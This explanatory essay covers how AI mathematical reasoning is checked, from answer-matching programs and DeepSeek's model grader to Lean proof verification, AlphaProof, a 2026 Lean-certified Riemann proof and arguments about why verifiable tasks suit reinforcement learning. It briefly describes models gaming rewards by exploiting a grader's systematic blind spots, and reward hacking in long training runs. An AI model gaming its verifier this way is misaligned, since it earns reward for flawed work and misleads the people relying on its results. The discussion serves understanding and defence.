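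Checking programs usually err by rejecting a correct answer. A model may write "x = 3 or x = −2" where the reference has the set {−2, 3}, or give a decimal where the program expects a fraction. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to recheck answers that a rule-based program had marked wrong in a large set of training problems. The models labelled more than 38% of these answers correct. Better programming can reduce such errors but not eliminate them. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide in every case whether two expressions built from familiar functions are equal.

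Wrongly rejecting an attempt mostly slows training, but wrongly accepting one can teach the model bad mathematics. Some wrong acceptances come from guessing. A blind guess succeeds one time in four on a multiple-choice question with four options, but only one time in a thousand on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Other wrong acceptances come from bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, so a matching program gives that attempt the full reward. Training on many problems discourages this trick, because cancelling the sevens in 17/74 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. It does much less to discourage gaps in reasoning that rarely change the answer, such as guessing a general pattern from the first few cases.

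The reasoning models of early 2025 were strong on contests with numerical answers but poor at proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave them the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs, and had experts mark the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and every other model scored less than 5%. By July, the best models were writing gold-medal proofs. A proof has no final answer to look up, so developers who want to reward one directly need a verifier that checks the argument.

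### Grading proofs with a language model

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it could not mark them reliably. In November 2025 it published a way to do so in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), using a model grader, which is a language model used as a verifier. The grader reads a proof in ordinary language, lists its faults and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound argument with small errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0.

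To build the grader, DeepSeek collected about 17,500 contest problems that ask for proofs, had one of its models attempt them, and paid experts to score a sample of the results. DeepSeek then trained the grader with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the grader's score and the expert's, so giving 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 still earned half the reward.

This reward has the same weakness as matching final answers, because a grader can give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that aren't there. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check the grader's report. This model judges whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score, and DeepSeek made its verdict part of the grader's reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed about as accurate as before. The checking model produced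 these quality figures, so they are weaker evidence than experts' ratings would have been.

The finished grader provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depended on this assessment, so it received more reward for reporting a gap than for rating a flawed proof as perfect. As the model's proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek needed new labels to train the grader. The grader read each proof many times, and the checking model examined any faults it reported. A fault lowered the proof's score if enough of these checks confirmed it. This procedure fully replaced the human experts in the last two rounds of training.

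DeepSeek reports that the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a collection of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.9%. The IMO-ProofBench score deserves some weight because solutions to both contests had been public for months by then.

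The best results took a lot of checking. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and graded each of them 64 times. It then rewrote the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 gradings. The first round alone took 4,096 gradings, each a long piece of written reasoning, whereas a program that matches final answers would have compared 64 numbers.

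Grading a proof repeatedly helps only to the extent that the grading errors are independent. If two graders each accept 1% of wrong proofs, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one wrong proof in 10,000. Sixty-four readings by the same model are much less informative than 64 readings by different experts, because the model can miss the same kind of mistake every time.

### When correct attempts are rare

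How much a small error rate matters depends on how often the model succeeds. Take a grader that accepts every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones, and give it 100,000 attempts at problems that the model solves 1% of the time. It accepts all 1,000 correct attempts and 990 of the 99,000 wrong ones, so half of the accepted attempts are wrong. If the model solves the problems only 0.1% of the time, the grader accepts 100 correct attempts and 999 wrong ones, and about 91% of the accepted attempts are wrong. In general, if a share *c* of the attempts is correct and the grader has a false-positive rate *f*, meaning that it accepts that share of the wrong ones, then

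wrong share of accepted attempts = *f*(1 − *c*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *c*) + *c*)

| Share of attempts that are correct | Wrong share of accepted attempts, false-positive rate 1% | Wrong share, false-positive rate 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 50% |

So a grader that is good enough for school problems can be nearly useless for research problems, even if it is no worse at spotting mistakes in them. To keep the share of accepted attempts that are wrong constant, the false-positive rate has to fall about as fast as the success rate. GRPO makes this worse because it gives the most weight to a lone accepted attempt in a group, and on a very hard problem that attempt is probably wrong.

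Random grading mistakes do limited damage. A wrong argument then passes only one time in a hundred while a correct one passes every time, so over many attempts training still favours the correct one. But if the grader always overlooks the same kind of gap, a proof with that gap gets the same reward as a correct proof, and models can learn to exploit this.

Wrong proofs are especially common for famous conjectures. People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Human referees may not be reliable enough to pick out a correct proof among so many wrong ones, particularly when the proofs are long. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it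 and declared themselves 99% certain, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales wanted more certainty, so he began a project to have a computer check the proof. He finished the project in 2014.

### What Lean checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013, when he was at Microsoft. A very short theorem in Lean looks like this:

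```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first part names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, *a* and *b*. The statement, that adding the numbers in either order gives the same result, is between the lone colon and `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which here just applies a theorem already in Lean's library.

Lean treats the statement as a type, which is programmers' label for a kind of data, such as "whole number" or "list of names". The proof is a program that must produce something of that type, so checking it becomes a routine task called type checking. *microlean macrolean* explains this correspondence between logic and programming as background to its experiments with Lean. In the example, `Nat.add_comm` works like a function that takes two numbers and returns a proof about them. If the proof had ended with `b a` instead of `a b`,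 the function would have returned a proof that b + a = a + b. A reader would let that pass, but Lean would reject it because its type differs from the stated one.

People write long proofs in Lean using commands called tactics instead of writing out the full proof by hand. Each tactic simplifies the goal or splits it into smaller ones. A large part of Lean called the elaborator turns the tactics into a complete proof in a minimal language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof step by step. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactics, the elaborator or whoever used them. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this division a natural fit for AI, because it doesn't matter how unreliable the source of a proof is. De Moura demonstrates a rejection with the claim that the list 1, 2, 3 stays the same when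 reversed. Lean's automation reduces the claim to "False", which can't be proved, and stops with an error.

Even after a proof passes the kernel, someone must check three more things to establish the theorem, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. One is the list of axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but an author can declare more, and a proof that assumes its own conclusion as an axiom will pass. A built-in command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.

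Lean also allows shortcuts. The word `sorry` makes Lean accept a gap in a proof for the time being. The American Institute of Mathematics uses it in a list of open problems, where the Riemann hypothesis is stated in one line with `sorry` in place of a proof. Some tactics also rely on Lean's compiler for part of the checking. The compiler is a far larger program than the kernel, and a fault in it could let an error through.

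The remaining item is statement faithfulness, meaning that the formal statement accurately expresses the intended theorem. The kernel works only with the formal statement, so a person has to compare it with the intended theorem.

Most of the effort in formal proof goes into writing it. The length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one is called the "de Bruijn factor". Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, suggests that this factor is probably very large in computational complexity, which would explain why few theorems from that field exist in Lean. For a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, the organisers divided the work into small goals, and software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to fill them in (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*,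 2026). Progress was steady but slow. A training run that needs millions of formal attempts can't depend on volunteers, so the model has to write the proofs itself.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write formal proofs in Lean, and in 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes a training loop in which the Lean kernel checks the proofs.

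The first step was to get enough problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements without proofs. Many were poor translations, but this mattered little for training. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that is either true or false, so the system could practise by trying to prove or disprove it. The translation has to be faithful only when somebody wants to claim that a particular theorem has been settled.

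AlphaProof then searched for a proof one tactic at a time. A neural network suggested promising tactics and estimated how much work was left, and the search concentrated on the branches that looked best, much as a chess program explores moves. Lean carried out each tactic and returned the goals that remained, or an error if the tactic didn't apply. A branch with no goals left was a finished proof, which Lean could verify. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, so shorter proofs scored higher. DeepMind trained the network on the proofs and disproofs the search had found, and the improved network then solved harder statements.

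AlphaProof received far more information than R1-Zero, which got a single score after thousands of tokens. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, so a successful attempt contains no invalid steps for training to reinforce. It can still contain pointless steps, which the penalty for each tactic discourages.

At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the faithfulness of the translations didn't depend on the language model. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the contest's hardest, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. For its hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original. This took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

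### Certifying the Riemann proof

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the best-known advocates of formal mathematics, published four questions to ask about any proof described as "checked in Lean". They were whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Eight days later Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, organised their certificate around Buzzard's questions. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, both endorsed the certificate.

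Compiling the code mostly took computing power. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the release had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an offline machine produced an identical export of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

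The export matters because a Lean file can contain ordinary computer programs as well as proofs. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking a much smaller Lean project, warns that malicious code anywhere in a project can spoil the verification or destroy files. The export contains only the finished proof in Lean's minimal language. A checker reads it without running any of the author's code, so a program hidden among the 17 million lines could not interfere with the check.

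To check what the code proves, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, using only definitions from Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a function of the checker con-leche, showed that this statement was identical to Alpöge's final theorem. Without this step, an author could redefine the zeta function somewhere in the library and prove a theorem that looks right but concerns a different function. The volunteers also confirmed that the Mathlib files in the release matched the official ones byte for byte. They found no `sorry`, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

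Several checkers examined the proof itself. Their progress by 22 November, combining the accounts of Maier, Head Topics and Xataka, was as follows.

| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's own kernel | The official version, written in C++ | Accepted every file separately; run on the whole export unfinished |
| nanoda | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads |
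| lean4lean | Independent, written in Lean | Accepted the proof; five files needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof of its own reliability | Accepted the proof in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Comes with a proof of its own reliability | Accepted the proof |

The joint statement of 21 November listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. This seems to have been slightly premature, since that run was still going a day later. Part of the official comparator run was also unfinished, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. Xataka reported that comparator confirmed the theorem's statement and that every kernel accepted the proof. No check had rejected the proof.

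Hales's project on the Kepler conjecture took more than eleven years because his team had to write the formal proof, whereas Alpöge and Claude delivered theirs ready to check. Comparing the two efforts therefore doesn't tell us how much faster checking has become. But they do show that a powerful computer can check even a gigantic formal proof in minutes or hours, so checking time no longer limits what people can verify.

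A fault in the kernel could still make it accept a false proof. Lean's kernel has had bugs, and the risk mattered more than usual here because some of Alpöge's code skipped the checks that Lean normally makes before passing a proof to the kernel. The main protection is to run several kernels, since a mistake in one programmer's Rust code is unlikely to recur in another's C++. Anyone can write a kernel and submit it to a public test site, and a disagreement between two kernels exposes faults that neither would reveal alone, as Lean FRO (2026) explains.

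Independent programs could all share a flaw in the logical rules they implement. For con-leche and con-ron, a formal proof rules this out by showing that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, which nearly all mathematicians assume. A false proof could have survived only by exploiting different faults in several programs at once, or a contradiction in set theory. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was "approximately zero". That seems right if the question is only whether the formal statement follows from the axioms.

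Most mathematicians did not run the checks themselves and trust those who did. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He compares a proof to a dialogue in which a sceptic refuses every step until the prover leaves no choice. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but he thinks mathematicians learn by playing it themselves. This is a fairly weak objection to relying on the certificate, because the files are public and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. His point about understanding is stronger, since no kernel provides it.

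### Does the formal statement say the right thing?

It is easy to make a subtle mistake when translating a theorem into Lean. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. These conventions are convenient for programming, but a careless translation that involves a difference or a quotient can turn a hard theorem into a trivial or false one. The kernel will accept a valid proof of the trivial version without warning.

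For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge avoided most of this risk by using a statement he had not written. A journal paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), had described it well before his proof, and experts in both number theory and Lean had examined it. It matches the usual version, except that it also excludes the point 1.

The zeta function grows without limit near 1 and has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns it an arbitrary value at 1 by convention, and the statement excludes 1 so that this choice can't affect the meaning. People who read the definitions by hand after the announcement agreed that they express the classical hypothesis.

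Indirect evidence also suggests that the statement is faithful. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. Volunteers derived the inequality by combining Alpöge's theorem with an existing Lean proof of this connection, and the result passed a complete comparator run. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been trivially true by some accident of definition, it could hardly have implied a deep fact about divisors that is much simpler to state than the hypothesis itself.

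A faithful statement can still be narrower than its name suggests. Alpöge's release also proves a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for the Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... As Maier notes, mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much broader families of functions, and the proof doesn't cover those.

People have to approve each statement, but programs can then check any number of proofs of it, however long, without more human work. For Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, people carefully review each new problem, and comparator then checks all the submitted solutions automatically. SafeVerify, a similar tool listed on Lean's package index Reservoir, compares a submitted file with a reference file. It can check the olympiad solutions that ByteDance published for its Seed Prover.

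That arrangement suits a benchmark or a single famous conjecture, but it doesn't help much with OpenAI's 722 papers, many of which came with Lean files. Each paper makes its own claim, and most of these new claims had no statement that experts had already vetted, so someone who knows the subject has to compare each paper's theorem with its formal version.

### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem also came with a Lean proof, which persuaded mathematicians that the paper was worth trying to understand. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study that revealed a mismatch between the two. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does describe a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but that it differs from the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).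 OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, the result is much better supported than the paper's written argument. A Lean proof shows that its formal statement is true, so anyone who agrees that this statement faithfully expresses the theorem can accept the theorem. It supports the written argument only if the two follow the same steps. If they don't, the written proof hasn't been machine-checked, and referees have to examine it like any other long paper. A reader who finds a gap in it can't assume that the Lean code fills it, because the code may not use that part of the argument.

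This problem can't arise with the Riemann proof in its original form, because Alpöge published no full written argument that the code could contradict. Later explanations of the proof could have this problem, but a mistake in one of them would not be evidence against the theorem.

All of these checks also require access to the proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies modern particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense, a claim related to another of the Millennium problems. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Outsiders can't run a kernel on the argument or compare its statement with the prize problem, so for now they have only OpenAI's word for the claim.

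## Why did mathematics suit this training better than other subjects?

Many AI researchers think models advanced so quickly in mathematics mainly because answers can be checked easily and reliably. But mathematics has other advantages, such as centuries of written work and no need for a laboratory, and some of these might have produced much the same lead even without easy checking.

### Wei and Karpathy on checking

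The best-known version of the explanation is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Wei first observes that solving a task and checking the solution can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some proposals are much easier to make than to check. Anyone can recommend a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

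Wei's "verifier's law" states that AI is easier to train on a task in proportion to how easy the task is to check. He breaks this down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
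5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

He argues that a neural network learns most when all five conditions hold, because developers can then make many updates and each one carries a lot of information. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

The word "proportion" is imprecise, since nobody has a unit for how checkable a task is. The evidence is also limited by which benchmarks become popular. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them, but he adds that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the pattern doesn't show that models solved these benchmarks because they were easy to check.

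Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the same idea in terms of practice. He argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether someone could specify it exactly, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether a program can check the result, because a model can then practise the task. The practice environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Models have to learn everything else by imitation or by generalising from what they practised. Karpathy thinks this is why they are superb at some tasks and poor at others.

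The entries below are judgements about typical training tasks: solving mathematics problems with a known answer or a formal proof, repairing software that has tests, breaking into simulated networks, experimenting on living cells, and writing essays on open questions. The first five conditions come from Wei and the last three from Karpathy, neither of whom scores whole subjects.

| Condition | Mathematics | Software | Security exercises | Laboratory biology | Essays |
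| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, days to months | Quick to grade, slow to fact-check |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a model grader |
| Low noise | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Continuous reward | Usually not | Partly (share of tests passed) | Partly (stages completed) | Often | Partly, as readers disagree |
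| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with fresh material | Yes |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | Partly (each attempt needs its own network) | No | Yes |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Only with a model grader |

Biology and essay writing suit this training poorly, for different reasons. Experiments in biology take a long time, though they usually give a definite result. A model can grade an essay in seconds, but people will disagree about whether the grade is right.

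Of Wei's conditions, mathematics fails only the continuous reward, because a nearly correct attempt usually gets the same mark as a hopeless one. Wei concedes that most benchmarks have this problem and suggests averaging the marks over many examples. The average gives a model a graded score, but his condition requires ranking solutions to the same problem, and the average doesn't rank two failed ones. R1-Zero improved greatly without such a ranking. Laboratory biology often has one, since an experiment can measure how strongly a drug binds to its target, yet AI hasn't advanced faster there than in mathematics. A continuous reward therefore seems helpful but not necessary.

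Some mathematical problems meet all five conditions. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, and a slightly better arrangement gets a slightly better score. Google built AlphaEvolve for problems like this, and the system works by repeatedly revising its best candidates. By September 2026 it had made progress on 23 of 67 problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Two other systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and DeepMind's Aletheia, had resolved 13 of some 700 problems left by Paul Erdős, most of which have a yes-or-no answer. Making progress on a problem is easier than resolving it, so the comparison is only weak evidence that graded rewards help.

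The table also makes mathematics look slightly better suited to this training than it naturally is, because people had to build its checks. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without an answer key, a competition answer is almost as hard to check as to find. Traditional research mathematics would fail the speed condition badly. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof. Lean's kernel does it in minutes, but only because people spent years developing Lean and its library, and models then learned to write in it.

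Formal proof also lets people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence that every piece is correct (Quanta Magazine, *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, 2026). Neither Wei nor Karpathy lists this advantage. Software has it only in part, because components that pass their own tests can still fail together.

### What a slow check costs

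If a training run needs a million checks and each takes one second, a single machine can finish them in under 12 days. If each check were a week-long experiment, a laboratory running 1,000 at a time would need 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. For the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training, the same laboratory would need about a century.

Extra laboratory benches help only up to a point, because the model has to learn from one batch of attempts before it writes the next. R1-Zero trained on about 650 batches of 8,192 attempts each. With 8,192 benches, every experiment in a batch could run at once, but each batch would still take a week because extra benches don't make cells grow faster. The whole run would take twelve and a half years.

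Wei gives this as the reason progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. The arithmetic supports him on training by trial and error, but a model might still learn biology well in some other way, such as by reading.

### Other possible causes

One rival explanation is that mathematics has more problems with known answers, including tens of thousands from competitions. To separate the effect of having more problems from the effect of being able to check answers, researchers could keep the check the same and vary the number of problems, or train on problems that have a check but no answer key. AlphaProof comes close to the second experiment because it learned from statements that came without proofs. So a strong check can replace an answer key, at least in formal mathematics.

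Computers can also generate unlimited new mathematics problems. Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math* presents this as a key advantage for Harmonic, since other AI companies run short of data. Sequoia is an investment firm promoting a start-up, so its page is weak evidence that the generated problems made a large difference. Comparing two models trained with the same check, one only on problems written by people and the other also on generated problems, would measure the effect. A generated problem is useful for RLVR only if it comes with a check, so this advantage is more a result of checkability than a separate explanation.

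The amount of written mathematics is a more serious rival explanation. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the base model sometimes gets right, and base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics. In May 2026, Castelvecchi judged in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature. Even the unit distance result, which Quanta Magazine calls innovative, used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

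The database language Q helps separate the two causes, because its answers can be checked reliably but there is very little text about it. Ordinary GRPO got a model to only 5% on Q, so reliable checking isn't enough when the model has read almost nothing about the subject. Plenty of text isn't enough either, since law and history have it and haven't had a similar run of new results.

Mathematics problems are also self-contained. A competition problem includes everything the solver needs, while a business decision may depend on years of unwritten history. Karpathy's list of tasks where AI lags includes those that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. These tasks are hard both to check and to state in full, so either difficulty could explain the lag. Researchers could test this by comparing repairs to a company's vast private software, which good tests can check, with essays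 based entirely on a supplied document, which are self-contained but harder to check. If checkability matters more, models should improve faster at the repairs.

Mathematics requires no equipment, but that can't by itself explain why AI advanced fastest there, because writing essays requires none either. Needing equipment may hold a subject back only because equipment is slow. An automated laboratory that returned results within seconds would settle the question. If models learned its experiments as quickly as they learned algebra, the obstacle was the delay rather than the equipment itself.

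Finally, AI companies chose to work on mathematics. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck regards it as a natural yardstick for artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because one mistake can ruin a long argument and a model must learn to find its own errors. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he adds that mathematics is also practical to work on because the problems are clearly stated and nobody argues about whether an answer is right. Erdős's problems are a good showcase for AI, and Scientific American notes that they also make a convenient benchmark because there are so many.

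If AI advanced fastest in mathematics because companies gave it more attention, then it should have advanced slowly in checkable subjects that no company cared about. Figures on how much computing power each company uses for each subject would help test this, but the companies keep most of them private. Castelvecchi reports that many of the advances came from general-purpose models without special mathematical training. This is evidence against a narrow effort aimed only at mathematics, but perhaps only weak evidence, since mathematics was a large part of the general training of models such as R1.

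The companies' choice also depends partly on checkability. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI could get a headline from the unit distance problem because the company had clearly solved it. A company that announced a really good new conjecture would have to ask the public to take its word that the conjecture was good.

### Training without an exact check

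*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) ran a more direct test, training copies of the same small model with different rewards. One copy was trained on mathematics with an exact check. Another was trained on chat requests with a reward model that had no access to reference answers.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, training with the exact check raised accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8%, and training with the reward model raised it to 79.2%. On a set of olympiad problems, the copy trained with the reward model did better, scoring 43.6% compared with 41.3%. The exact check had a clear advantage only on the AIME, where it raised the score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while the reward model raised it to 11.7%. Most of the improvement on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning mistakes rather than tidier answers.

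So a model can improve at mathematics without an exact check or even mathematics problems to practise on, but these gains were much smaller than the more than 60 points that R1-Zero gained on the AIME. Almost any sensible reward may encourage a model to work more carefully at first, but long runs make reward hacking more likely, so the experiment doesn't show that training with a reward model could have matched R1-Zero's gain.

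OpenAI's gold medal at the 2025 olympiad also fits poorly with a simple version of the explanation. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that a team of three prepared the model in two months, using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks and no formal proof tools. A model grader like the one DeepSeek later described could have supplied the reward. If so, the training still had a verifier, but a slower and less reliable one than Wei's conditions require.

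### Software and security

Software and security exercises can also be checked automatically, and models improved at them about as fast as at mathematics. Wei and Karpathy would predict this, and it counts against any explanation that depends on something unique to mathematics. But it is only weak evidence for checkability over most of the other causes, because those causes also apply to programming. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, programming needs no laboratory, and AI companies had strong commercial reasons to work on it.

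This explanation also predicts that training will be less effective in software, where tests are noisier than mathematical checks. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning produced consistently larger gains in mathematics than in programming when small models were trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions. The paper attributes the difference partly to the tests, because a faulty program can pass a short list of tests and a sound one can fail over formatting or an unusual case.

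Another reason it gives is that judging a program means considering more things at once, such as rare inputs and running time. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of noise in the marks. Researchers could do so by corrupting the marks in mathematics until they were as unreliable as software tests. If the gains in mathematics then shrank to the size of those in programming, noise alone would be enough to explain the difference.

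Checking code also takes more machinery, because the code has to run in a suitable environment, as *Aryabhata 2* (2026) notes. Software still advanced quickly despite both drawbacks, which suggests that Wei's conditions work more like thresholds a subject has to meet than like measures that its progress is proportional to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the requirement in roughly this way, saying that the reward can be imperfect as long as a model that pursues it gets better at the real task.

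The check for success may be more reliable in security exercises than in software repair. In one common type of exercise, the organisers hide a string of text inside a computer system, and anyone who submits the string has almost certainly broken in. If the reliability of the check were the deciding factor, AI should have advanced faster in these exercises than in software repair, but the available measurements are too patchy to show whether it did.

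### Differences within mathematics

AI "seems to do a lot better at certain types of maths than others", Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester told Physics World. Lean can check a proof in any branch of mathematics, so these differences can't arise because only some proofs are checkable.

Olympiad problems come from algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangement. In 2024 AI solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, using what Sanderson calls brute force in the interview with Patel. The contest had two combinatorics problems that year, and he thinks Google would have won gold if one of them had been geometry instead. A year later OpenAI's model failed only on the sixth problem, another combinatorics problem, about covering a grid with tiles.

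Solutions to geometry problems seem easier to search for than solutions to combinatorics problems. A geometry solver can turn points and lines into coordinates and work through the algebra, or try a fairly small set of extra lines and circles. A combinatorics problem may need an idea that doesn't help with other problems.

AI soon made progress in combinatorics too. One of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 concerns how many points can all be joined to each other with coloured lines before a triangle of a single colour becomes unavoidable. OpenAI's model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

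Gowers noticed that models had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding an example or counterexample, a single object with some surprising property. But he doubts that they are especially good at proving statements of the form "there is an object such that". Nearly all research involves looking for something that exists, even if it is only a useful intermediate claim. The logical form of a statement also doesn't reliably show whether it counts as an example. "Every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes" has almost the same form as a famous result about the existence of certain unusual spaces, but mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example.

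Gowers suggests that the real advantage is in the method of search. Models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can afford many failures. He lists eight ways of looking for an example and expects models to do well at four of them:

- trying standard examples one after another
- choosing an object at random
- choosing a typical object from an infinite collection
- building an object in stages to meet a long list of easy requirements

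Gowers expects more difficulty with three methods: leaving the object unspecified until the proof reveals what it must be like, trying to prove the opposite and studying where that fails, and repairing one failed guess after another. He doesn't say where the remaining method, combining standard examples, belongs. The first three require a sense of whether one is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". A mathematician with a good nose abandons most lines of thought early and so can find ideas too deep for exhaustive search to reach.

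His evidence is informal. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without visible progress. Experts who study AI solutions often decide that the approach was less novel than it first seemed. Gowers had made a similar point in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, and added that plenty of good human mathematics also consists of combining known ideas.

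If models do lack this sense, their training may be part of the reason. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so training data rarely shows how a mathematician decided to give up on an approach. An outcome reward doesn't help, because an attempt that reaches the answer after twenty dead ends gets the same reward as one that goes straight to it. Gowers proposes penalising models for exploring too many dead ends or taking answers from the literature, then seeing whether they solve different kinds of problem.

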